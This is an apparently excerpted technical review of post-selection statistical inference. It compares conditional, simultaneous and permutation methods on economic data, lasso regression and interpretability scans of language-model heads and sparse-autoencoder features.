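The clearest example of conditioning giving narrower intervals than a simultaneous correction comes from economic data. *Inference on effect size after multiple hypothesis testing* (Dzemski, Okui and Wang, 2025) studied 371 mutual funds, using monthly returns from 2000 to April 2024. It estimated each fund's alpha, the part of its return that five standard risk factors do not explain. The Holm procedure, a stepwise refinement of Bonferroni, identified five funds with significantly positive alphas.

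They then calculated 90% intervals for the five funds. The conditional intervals were 71.5%, 75.6%, 77%, 85.8% and 108% as wide as Bonferroni intervals corrected for all 371 funds. Selecting with a procedure that controls the false discovery rate gave the same five funds and similar widths.

The gain comes entirely from correcting for fewer intervals. The conditional intervals correct for five funds, with a critical value of 2.33 before conditioning, and the simultaneous ones correct for 371, with a critical value of 3.64. This difference alone would make the conditional intervals 0.64 times as wide as the simultaneous ones, but conditioning widened all five, by about 12% for the fund with the lowest width ratio. For the fund closest to the significance threshold, conditioning more than cancelled the gain. Its estimate was about 4.3 standard errors above zero, compared with a threshold of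 about 3.5, and its conditional interval included zero although the fund had passed the test.

A local correction would have helped little here, because with 371 candidates and a threshold of 3.5, it drops only funds with estimates about 5 standard errors below zero. A max-t correction might have given narrower intervals than Bonferroni, because funds that hold similar assets have correlated returns, but Dzemski and colleagues did not include one. Their result shows that conditional intervals can be narrower than Bonferroni intervals when there are a few clear winners among a few hundred candidates. It does not show how much of that advantage would remain against a stronger simultaneous method.

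Conditional intervals did much worse in another application in the same paper, which reanalyses an experiment in which a charity offered to match donations. Potential donors were divided into four groups by whether their county and state had voted Republican or Democratic, and two groups showed significant effects. The conditional interval was 7% narrower than the simultaneous interval for the stronger effect, but three to eight times as wide for the weaker one, depending on the test used for selection.

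The same experiment shows that the choice of what to condition on can matter even more. Dzemski and colleagues also compared four outcomes in all donors together. One outcome narrowly failed the Holm test, and its estimate was correlated with that of a significant outcome, the amount given including the match. When they conditioned on which outcomes were significant and which were not, the interval for the amount including the match was 17 times as wide as the simultaneous one. The two intervals were almost equally wide when they conditioned only on the significant outcomes being significant.

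In a scan of 1,024 heads, a researcher who conditions on which heads passed and which failed could face the same problem, since some heads are likely to fall just below the significance threshold. Conditioning only on the heads that passed seems more suitable if the result can be interpreted without knowing which heads failed.

### Regression with the lasso

The lasso is a hard case for conditional methods because it often selects predictors that only just qualify. Zrnic and Fithian tested this with 1,000 observations and coefficients that were zero, equal to the lasso penalty or twice the penalty. A coefficient equal to the penalty is close to the boundary between selection and rejection. The conditional intervals varied greatly in width, and their median width was noticeably larger than that of the local intervals.

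In a second test with ten predictors, the local method was better when the true coefficients were near the boundary, and the conditional method was better when they were clearly above it. Hybrid inference did well throughout, partly because there were few predictors. With more than 20 predictors, there are over a million possible models, so full PoSI and the hybrid method that depends on it were impractical to compute.

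Kammer and colleagues had earlier made an independent comparison for biomedical research. They simulated 630 scenarios with four predictors and 117 with 17 predictors of realistic types. They ran each scenario 900 times, with 5, 10 or 50 observations per predictor. They chose the lasso penalty by cross-validation, as most analysts do, although the conditional method assumes a fixed penalty.

In the scenarios with 17 predictors, the median coverage of conditional intervals was less than one percentage point below the 90% target. But in 26% of those runs some intervals were unstable, usually because they did not contain their own estimates, and 2% of runs produced infinite intervals. A single weak predictor could make the intervals for every coefficient extremely wide. PoSI intervals were generally narrower than the conditional ones and much more stable, but were the widest of all for strong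 predictors.

*A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals* (2025) reports an even higher rate of failure in larger problems. With 100 observations, the lasso selected at least one predictor in 726 of 1,000 simulations, and 571 of those 726 produced at least one infinite conditional interval. With 400 observations, 626 of 1,000 simulations produced at least one infinite interval, although the median interval was infinite in only 39. The lasso kept 73 predictors on average in these larger samples, so each dataset had many chances to include one near the boundary.

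Kammer and colleagues also analysed data from 251 men to find which measurements predict body fat. The conditional intervals excluded zero for four predictors: abdomen, wrist, height and age. The data-splitting intervals excluded zero for only the first three, and the PoSI intervals for only the first two. Kammer and colleagues recommend conditional intervals in most cases, data splitting when observations are plentiful, and PoSI when there are few predictors and false positives are the main concern. They also suggest first repeating the selection on resampled data to check whether the selected model is stable.

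### The pattern across the studies

The following comparisons include both a conditional interval and a full simultaneous one.

| Data | Candidates | Conditional interval compared with simultaneous |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, extreme days | 365 | Much wider |
| Temperature, warmest location | 2,048 | Narrower |
| Politeness regression | 21 | Narrower, close to an ordinary interval |
| Mutual funds | 371 | 14–28% narrower for four funds, 8% wider for one |
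| Donor groups | 4 | 7% narrower for one group, 3 to 8 times as wide for the other |
| Biomedical simulations | 17 predictors | Usually wider, but narrower for strong predictors |

The distance from the selection boundary explains these results better than the number of candidates does. The conditional method did badly with four donor groups and well with 2,048 locations, which agrees with the theory that the winner's lead determines the width of a conditional interval. A researcher can calculate that lead from the scores, but has to choose the method before looking at them, or the choice becomes part of the selection.

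None of these studies measured more than 2,048 candidates separately. The biomedical simulations involved about 1.1 million coefficients across all submodels of 17 predictors, but the errors in those coefficients are all combinations of only 17 independent errors. Claims about a million features therefore rest on calculation. The calculation is reliable for normal errors, and the critical value for 90% simultaneous coverage rises from 3.9 with 1,000 candidates to 5.3 with a million. Simulations like these have not tested whether real scores are close enough to normal that far into the tails. Conditional and hybrid intervals lost coverage with skewed errors and only 100 candidates, and the scores of rarely active features can be far more skewed.

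## What studies of real networks have done

Researchers who scan real networks have handled selection mainly with permutation tests, held-out data and corrections for short lists of planned comparisons. None of the 2025 and 2026 studies described below applies PoSI, locally simultaneous inference or the zoom correction to a network's components. Robbani's scan of Mistral-7B comes closest, comparing the best of 1,024 heads with the best that chance would produce. Another group has developed conditional tests for neural networks, but those tests account for noise in a single input and do not test components.

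### A scan of 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B

Robbani asked whether the distances between demographic groups inside Mistral-7B match the differences between those groups' opinions. The opinions came from the American Trends Panel, a series of US surveys by Pew. Each group, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29, combined two attributes. There were six types of combination, with 18 to 33 groups in each.

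For each pair of groups of the same type, Robbani measured how much their survey answers differed, and how much the network's activations differed between prompts describing the two groups. The score of a location $\ell$ in the network is the rank correlation between these two sets of distances:

$$\rho_\ell=\mathrm{Spearman}\big(\{D^{\text{survey}}_{ij}\}_{i<j},\ \{D^{\ell}_{ij}\}_{i<j}\big).$$

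Robbani scored 1,089 locations: the 1,024 heads, the 32 feed-forward blocks that alternate with the attention layers, and 33 points along the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output. For each of six types of group, each location had a score under each of four prompt wordings and an average over the wordings, which made 32,670 scores in total.

For every type, the best location was a head. To find out how well a head could score by luck, Robbani shuffled the group labels in the survey data 2,000 times for each type, each time recalculating the scores of all 1,024 heads and recording the highest. Shuffling whole groups was necessary because the 18 groups form 153 pairs, and pairs that share a group are not independent.

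With shuffled labels, the best head had an average correlation of 0.21 to 0.32, depending on the type. The 95th percentile, which serves as the significance threshold, was between 0.34 and 0.46. A correlation of 0.3 would therefore be unremarkable for the winner of this scan. The real winners scored higher:

| Groups defined by | Best head | p-value | New prompt wording | New groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
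| Age and party | 0.74 | below 0.0005 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Education and income | 0.68 | below 0.0005 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Religion and party | 0.60 | below 0.0005 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Race and party | 0.61 | below 0.0005 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Race and ideology | 0.50 | 0.0025 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Race and religion | 0.45 | 0.0155 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

The last two columns are held-out estimates. Robbani got the first by choosing the head on three prompt wordings and scoring it on the fourth. The second is the median score over 200 random splits of the groups into halves, with the head chosen on one half and scored on the other.

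### What the permutation test and the held-out estimates established

The permutation test showed that the best head in each type scored too high to be a chance maximum. The evidence is weakest for the race and religion type, whose p-value rises from 0.0155 to 0.093 when multiplied by six to allow for the six types. Robbani repeated the scan on three versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with 1,152 heads. In all three, the other five types passed the test but the race and religion type failed, with p-values from 0.062 to 0.15.

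A significant result does not make the winning score any less inflated, so Robbani used the held-out estimates as the main figures. They are 15% to 20% below the winning score for age and party, and 29% to 53% below it for race and religion. Selection explains only part of this drop. The score on a new wording uses only that wording, while the winning score is an average over four, and some heads' scores depend heavily on the wording. The best head for race and religion scored 0.45 with one wording and 0.16 with another. A head chosen on half the groups is also likely to be slightly worse.

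The held-out estimates do not always describe a particular head. For religion and party, the same head was chosen in 87 of the 200 splits. For race and religion, no head was chosen more than 22 times, so the estimate of 0.21 shows how well this way of choosing a head typically works, and is little guide to any one head. The two held-out columns differ by as much as 0.11, but they do not form a confidence interval.

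Robbani also followed head 16 in layer 11 across all six types, after noticing that it kept appearing among the top ten. Robbani reports that it is significant in every type even after a Bonferroni correction for 1,024 heads. However, those p-values come from 1,000 shuffles, which cannot establish a p-value below about 0.001, and the correction multiplies that by 1,024, giving a value above 1.

The max-statistic test's thresholds give a better answer because they apply to all the heads at once, regardless of how a researcher came to notice one. In five types, this head's correlation is between 0.47 and 0.67, above the highest threshold of 0.46. In the sixth, race and religion, it is 0.33, below the lowest threshold of 0.34. The test therefore supports the claim for five of the six types.

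Simultaneous intervals for these correlations would be hard to obtain. As a rough guide, a bootstrap with 1,024 candidates needs well over 333 independent observations, and each type has at most 33 groups. A permutation test is safer here because it is valid with any number of groups.

The local and zoom corrections would not help much either. If the errors in the correlations are about as large as the shuffled data suggest, a head would have to trail the winner by at least 1.36 (4 × 0.34) before either method could shorten the lower end of the interval. Even with a winning score of 0.74, that head's correlation would have to be below −0.6. In the two types with the strongest results, 84% to 92% of the heads had correlations above 0.3.

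### Testing 32 layers with 12 independent pairs

A head can mirror the survey without influencing the network's answers, so Robbani tested for influence with activation patching on whole layers. The network read a survey question with a description of one group. Robbani took the outputs of all 32 heads in a layer, at the point where the prompt states the group, and replaced them with those from a prompt about another group. The score was how far the predicted answers moved towards the second group's real answers, compared with patching a randomly chosen layer.

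Each type had 12 pairs of groups with 20 questions per pair, giving 240 measurements for each layer. The 20 questions about a pair involve the same two groups, so their errors are related. Robbani ran the max-statistic test over the 32 layers twice, first treating all 240 measurements as independent and then using only the 12 pair averages. The second test used all $2^{12}$ = 4,096 ways of reversing the signs of the averages, with the same reversals in every layer.

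| Groups defined by | p-value of the best layer, 240 measurements | p-value of the best layer, 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Race and ideology | 0.0005 | 0.066 |
| Race and religion | 0.0005 | 0.122 |
| Age and party | 0.015 | 0.266 |
| Religion and party | 0.036 | 0.210 |
| Education and income | 0.143 | 0.822 |
| Race and party | 0.177 | 0.524 |

Four types appear significant in the first version and none in the second. Both versions correct for the same 32 layers, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption of independence.

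The strongest result, for race and ideology, was at layer 11. Robbani had already singled out that layer because of the head it contains, using prompts with no survey questions and no patching. On the same data, layer 11 has a p-value of 0.0020 when tested alone and 0.066 as the best of 32 layers. Robbani ran 12 single-layer tests, one at layer 11 and one at layer 1 for each type. Only nine were fixed in advance, because Robbani first noticed layer 1 while scanning three of the types. The threshold for 12 tests is 0.05/12 = 0.0042, and the single-layer p-value for race and ideology at layer 11 is below it.

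This finding therefore counts as significant only if Robbani chose layer 11 before seeing the patching results. The order of the experiments supports this, because the first patching experiments at layer 11 used three other types.

The number of pairs also limits larger scans. With 12 pairs, a sign-reversal test cannot give a p-value below 1/4,096, so no result could be significant after a Bonferroni correction for more than 204 candidates. The max-statistic test has no such strict limit but still has little power with 12 observations. Robbani concludes that future work needs more pairs, because extra questions about the same pairs would add little.

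### Intervals for heads and outcomes fixed in advance

Other researchers choose their heads and then calculate intervals as if they had fixed the choice in advance. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) studied Pythia-410M, a small language model with 384 heads. They varied how many times the letters B and C appeared in a prompt and looked for the heads that carried the effect on the model's answer. They ranked all the heads, kept 192, tested those one by one to leave 48, and then built a set of up to 12. Removing the chosen sets eliminated 65.5% to 91.6% of the effect.

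Li and colleagues state that their intervals treat the chosen heads as fixed, and they do not claim simultaneous coverage. Such intervals are valid if they are calculated from prompts that were not used to choose the heads. The main experiment used separate batches for selection and evaluation, but three of its four letter orderings allow only one prompt for each count, so for those orderings both batches contained copies of the same prompts. Li and colleagues give no intervals for those three. For the fourth, which arranges the letters at random, they give a 95% interval of 0.015 to 0.065 for the advantage of their search over a simpler ranking.

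Covering every set of up to 12 heads out of 384 would require a Bonferroni critical value of about 10.2, which helps explain why intervals for fixed sets are attractive. For single heads, however, the paper contains most of what a simultaneous interval needs. Li and colleagues estimate each head's direct contribution to the answer and prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, all $m$ estimates are within

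$$\nu\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2m/\delta)}{n}}$$

of their true values. Here $n$ is the number of independent pairs of prompts, and $\nu$ is a bound on how widely a head's scores vary. They use the result to show when a shortlist will contain the right heads, which requires the last head on the list to lead the next one by more than twice this distance. The same formula gives simultaneous intervals for all 384 contributions. At 95% its multiplier is 4.39, compared with 3.83 for a Bonferroni correction with normal errors. It does not cover the effect of removing a head or a set of heads.

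Li and colleagues tested a chosen set as a whole by repeating the entire search 99 times, each time randomly swapping the labels "high count" and "low count" within pairs of prompts. None of these searches found a set that scored as well as the real one, which gives a p-value of 0.01. This extends the max-statistic test to searches with several stages, because each repetition can find a good set by luck just as the original search could. Like Robbani's permutation test, it tests whether the result is a chance maximum but gives no interval for the size of the effect.

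Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Local Gains and Fixed-Assignment Set Losses in Shared Set Decoders*, report simultaneous intervals for a short list of outcomes. They studied DETR and DINO, two networks that detect objects in images. Both networks build up their detections in parallel slots that exchange information. Deleting one connection between two slots improved the detection in the receiving slot but made the full set of detections worse. They calculated max-t intervals separately for each network, using 10,000 bootstrap samples of 710 images.

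For DETR, the score of the receiving slot rose by 0.096, with an interval from 0.070 to 0.121. The score of the full set fell by 0.0057, with an interval from 0.0006 to 0.0109. A critical value 12% higher would make the full-set interval include zero, so whether it excludes zero depends on how many outcomes the list contains. The critical value stays low for a short list, and covering eight outcomes needs only 2.73 even without using correlations.

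For each image, Zhang and Zhang chose which connection to delete by applying a fixed rule to the unedited network's outputs. The effects of deletion could not influence this choice, so they did not have to correct for all the connections they could have deleted. Their intervals describe only the kind of connection that the rule picks.

### Knockoffs for sparse-autoencoder features

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) controlled the false discovery rate, a weaker standard than simultaneous coverage. Enkhbayar looked for features related to sentiment in Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. From a dictionary of 32,768 features, Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation, which the paper calls energy.

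Each of the 512 features then received a knockoff, a synthetic copy with the same correlations to the other features but no information of its own about sentiment. A classifier learned to predict sentiment from all 1,024 real and synthetic features. If $\beta_j$ is the weight it gave to feature $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ the weight of its knockoff, the feature's score is

$$W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j| .$$

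A feature that adds nothing to the others is as likely to lose to its knockoff by a given margin as to beat it by that margin. The number of features that lose by at least $t$ therefore estimates the number of false discoveries among those that win by at least $t$. The method uses the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge t\}}\le q .$$

With $q$ = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed it. At most 11 features can have lost by the same margin, since a twelfth would have pushed the ratio above 0.1.

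Enkhbayar suggests that researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false. But the guarantee limits only the average share of false discoveries over many repetitions, so more than 10% of any single list may be false. It also gives no interval for the strength of a feature's relationship with sentiment.

The preliminary cut is safe because it doesn't use the sentiment labels, but the guarantee then covers only the 512 features that remain. The 32,256 removed features may include rare ones with strong effects. One of the three highest-scoring features was active on 5.2% of inputs and passed the cut only because its activations were large enough.

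Features like this also cast doubt on the guarantee, which requires knockoffs to follow the same distribution as the real features. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a normal distribution, so if a feature is exactly zero on 95% of inputs, its knockoff would almost never be exactly zero. It is unknown how much this changes the false discovery rate.

Even a perfectly controlled list may contain features that have no effect when a researcher intervenes on them. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, raise this objection to knockoffs and other methods that rank features by their association with a behaviour. They prove that, in general, such associations do not determine even the sign of an intervention's effect. Ordinary prompts vary the activations only in certain directions, and an intervention may push them in another.

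In one example from Guo and colleagues, the network Gemma-2-9B completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature with the strongest association barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They picked this example after their main analysis, but the main results agree with it. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and another 1,755 to evaluate them. When an ablation had an effect, gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the activations, predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases. Association predicted it correctly in 17% to 35%.

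A simultaneous interval for the association would not have revealed this problem, so researchers who want to make claims about interventions need intervals for the effects of interventions. Getting these need not take much computation. One backward pass per prompt gives gradient estimates for all the features, and researchers can use these estimates to shortlist features and then ablate only those on new prompts.

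### Conditional tests for salient regions

Ichiro Takeuchi's group has applied conditional inference to networks that highlight part of their input. For example, a network that examines brain scans may mark a region as abnormal, and a doctor may want to know whether the region really differs from the rest of the scan. An ordinary test is invalid because the network chose the region from the same image that is being tested. *si4onnx* (Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2025) presents software that corrects for this.

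They treat the image $x$ as an unknown true image plus normally distributed noise with a known covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The method also requires the network to be piecewise linear. A network built from linear operations and ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero, has this property. Its possible inputs divide into many regions, and within each region the output is a linear function of the input. The test proceeds as follows:

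1. Run the network and record which pixels it highlights. Let $T=\eta^\top x$ be the average brightness of those pixels minus the average brightness of the others.
2. Separate the image into the part that determines $T$ and a remainder that is independent of it. Keeping the remainder fixed and varying $T$ gives a line of images, $x(z)=a+bz$.
3. Follow the line and find every point where a ReLU switches on or off or a pixel's saliency crosses the threshold for highlighting. Between these points everything is linear, so each one is the solution of a simple equation.
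4. Collect the stretches of the line, $\mathcal Z$, on which the network highlights exactly the same pixels as in the original image.
5. Compare the observed value of $T$ with a normal distribution restricted to those stretches:

$$p=P\big(|Z|>|T|\ \big|\ Z\in\mathcal Z\big),\qquad Z\sim N(0,\ \eta^\top\Sigma\,\eta).$$

This applies the polyhedral method to a network instead of the lasso. A simpler version uses only the stretch around the original image where no ReLU switches on or off. It is valid but less powerful, because it conditions on the network's internal state as well as on the highlighted pixels.

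Katsuoka and colleagues tested the method on images of 16 by 16 pixels. When the images were pure noise, the conditional p-values were uniformly distributed, as they should be, and ordinary p-values were too small. The Bonferroni correction had very little power because it corrected for all $2^{256}$ sets of pixels, which requires a critical value of 18.8. In the simulations with a signal, a square about five pixels wide was brighter than the background by three standard deviations of the noise. Even if the network highlighted exactly that square, the difference in brightness would be about 14 standard errors, which is below the critical value.

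This comparison overstates the advantage of conditioning, because Bonferroni is a poor simultaneous method for so many overlapping regions. Scheffé's method covers every weighted combination of the 256 pixels with a critical value of 17.2. A local correction could improve on this by counting only the regions that the network would highlight in similar images. Data splitting is not possible with a single image.

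The group has extended the approach to other networks. *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2025) tested networks that analyse graphs, including recordings of brain activity from 28 sensors over ten time windows. In simulations, the conditional test kept its error rate at 5%, while the Bonferroni correction, which allowed for $3^n$ possible selections among $n$ nodes, almost never rejected. *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* (Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues, 2026) tested tissue-slide patches that received high attention from a cancer-detection network. It compared each patch with a similar one from normal tissue and conditioned on the choice of both.

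In a scan of components, the randomness comes from the sample of prompts, but in these tests it comes only from the noise in one input. Their null hypothesis also concerns the input, so a small p-value means that the highlighted pixels differ from the others by more than noise can explain. It does not show that the network relies on those pixels.

These tests are hard to apply to large language models. A prompt consists of discrete words, so it has no normally distributed noise. Language models also contain operations that are not piecewise linear, such as the softmax in attention and the normalisation of activations. Nishino and colleagues can approximate some smooth functions with short straight segments, but they report that one kind of graph transformer does not fit their framework. Hashimoto and colleagues cite earlier work by the group on attention in transformers, so attention does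 not always rule out the tests. Computing time is also a problem because the number of linear regions grows exponentially with a network's depth and width. The line crosses only some of these regions, but it crosses more as the network grows.

A conditional interval for the best head in a scan avoids all of these obstacles. The researcher picks the head with the highest average score, and with enough prompts the heads' averages are approximately normal whatever the network computes. The calculation requires only those averages and their correlations, so it is no harder for a large model than for a small one with the same number of candidates.

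### Components that score well in random networks

A max-t correction would remove the chance correlations that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports in an untrained network, but not real associations that also appear in networks with random weights.

Such associations arise because an untrained network still assigns a different random vector to each word, and words carry information about sentiment. Some direction in its activations may therefore have a true correlation of, say, 0.3 with sentiment over all possible reviews. New reviews would also give a correlation of about 0.3, and a simultaneous interval would narrow around 0.3 as more reviews were added. Although the interval would be correct, a researcher would be wrong to conclude from it that the network had learned about sentiment during training.

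The same paper reviews evidence that this happens with many methods. Researchers have trained accurate classifiers on randomised word vectors and used sparse autoencoders to find features that look meaningful in randomly initialised language models. Circuit searches have produced several incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, even in random networks. A simple ablation score is less prone to this problem because an untrained network cannot perform the task, so removing one of its heads should have no consistent effect on the correct answer.

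The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on comparison networks. Randomising all the weights shows what the architecture and inputs produce without training. Randomising a single block shows whether the result depends on what that block has learned. A partly trained network shows when during training the result emerged. For classifiers trained on a network's activations, this kind of comparison removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

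Selection matters in these comparisons too. Head 7 of layer 12 in a random network does not correspond to the same head in the trained one, so the researcher should compare the best of 1,024 heads in the trained network with the best of 1,024 in each random network. With 19 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 20.

Robbani's study includes two related controls, although neither uses an untrained network. The first repeated the search with 1,024 random combinations of the residual stream, each the same size as a head's output. For religion and party, the held-out correlations were 0.44 for heads and 0.18 for random combinations. For education and income, they were 0.54 and 0.49, so choosing among real heads gained very little over choosing among random combinations.

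The second control adjusted for similarity between the groups' names, as measured by a separate language model. For education and income, whose category names have a natural order, this reduced the correlation for head 16 of layer 11 from 0.67 to 0.35. A simultaneous interval around 0.67 could be valid even if much of that correlation came from the wording of the categories.
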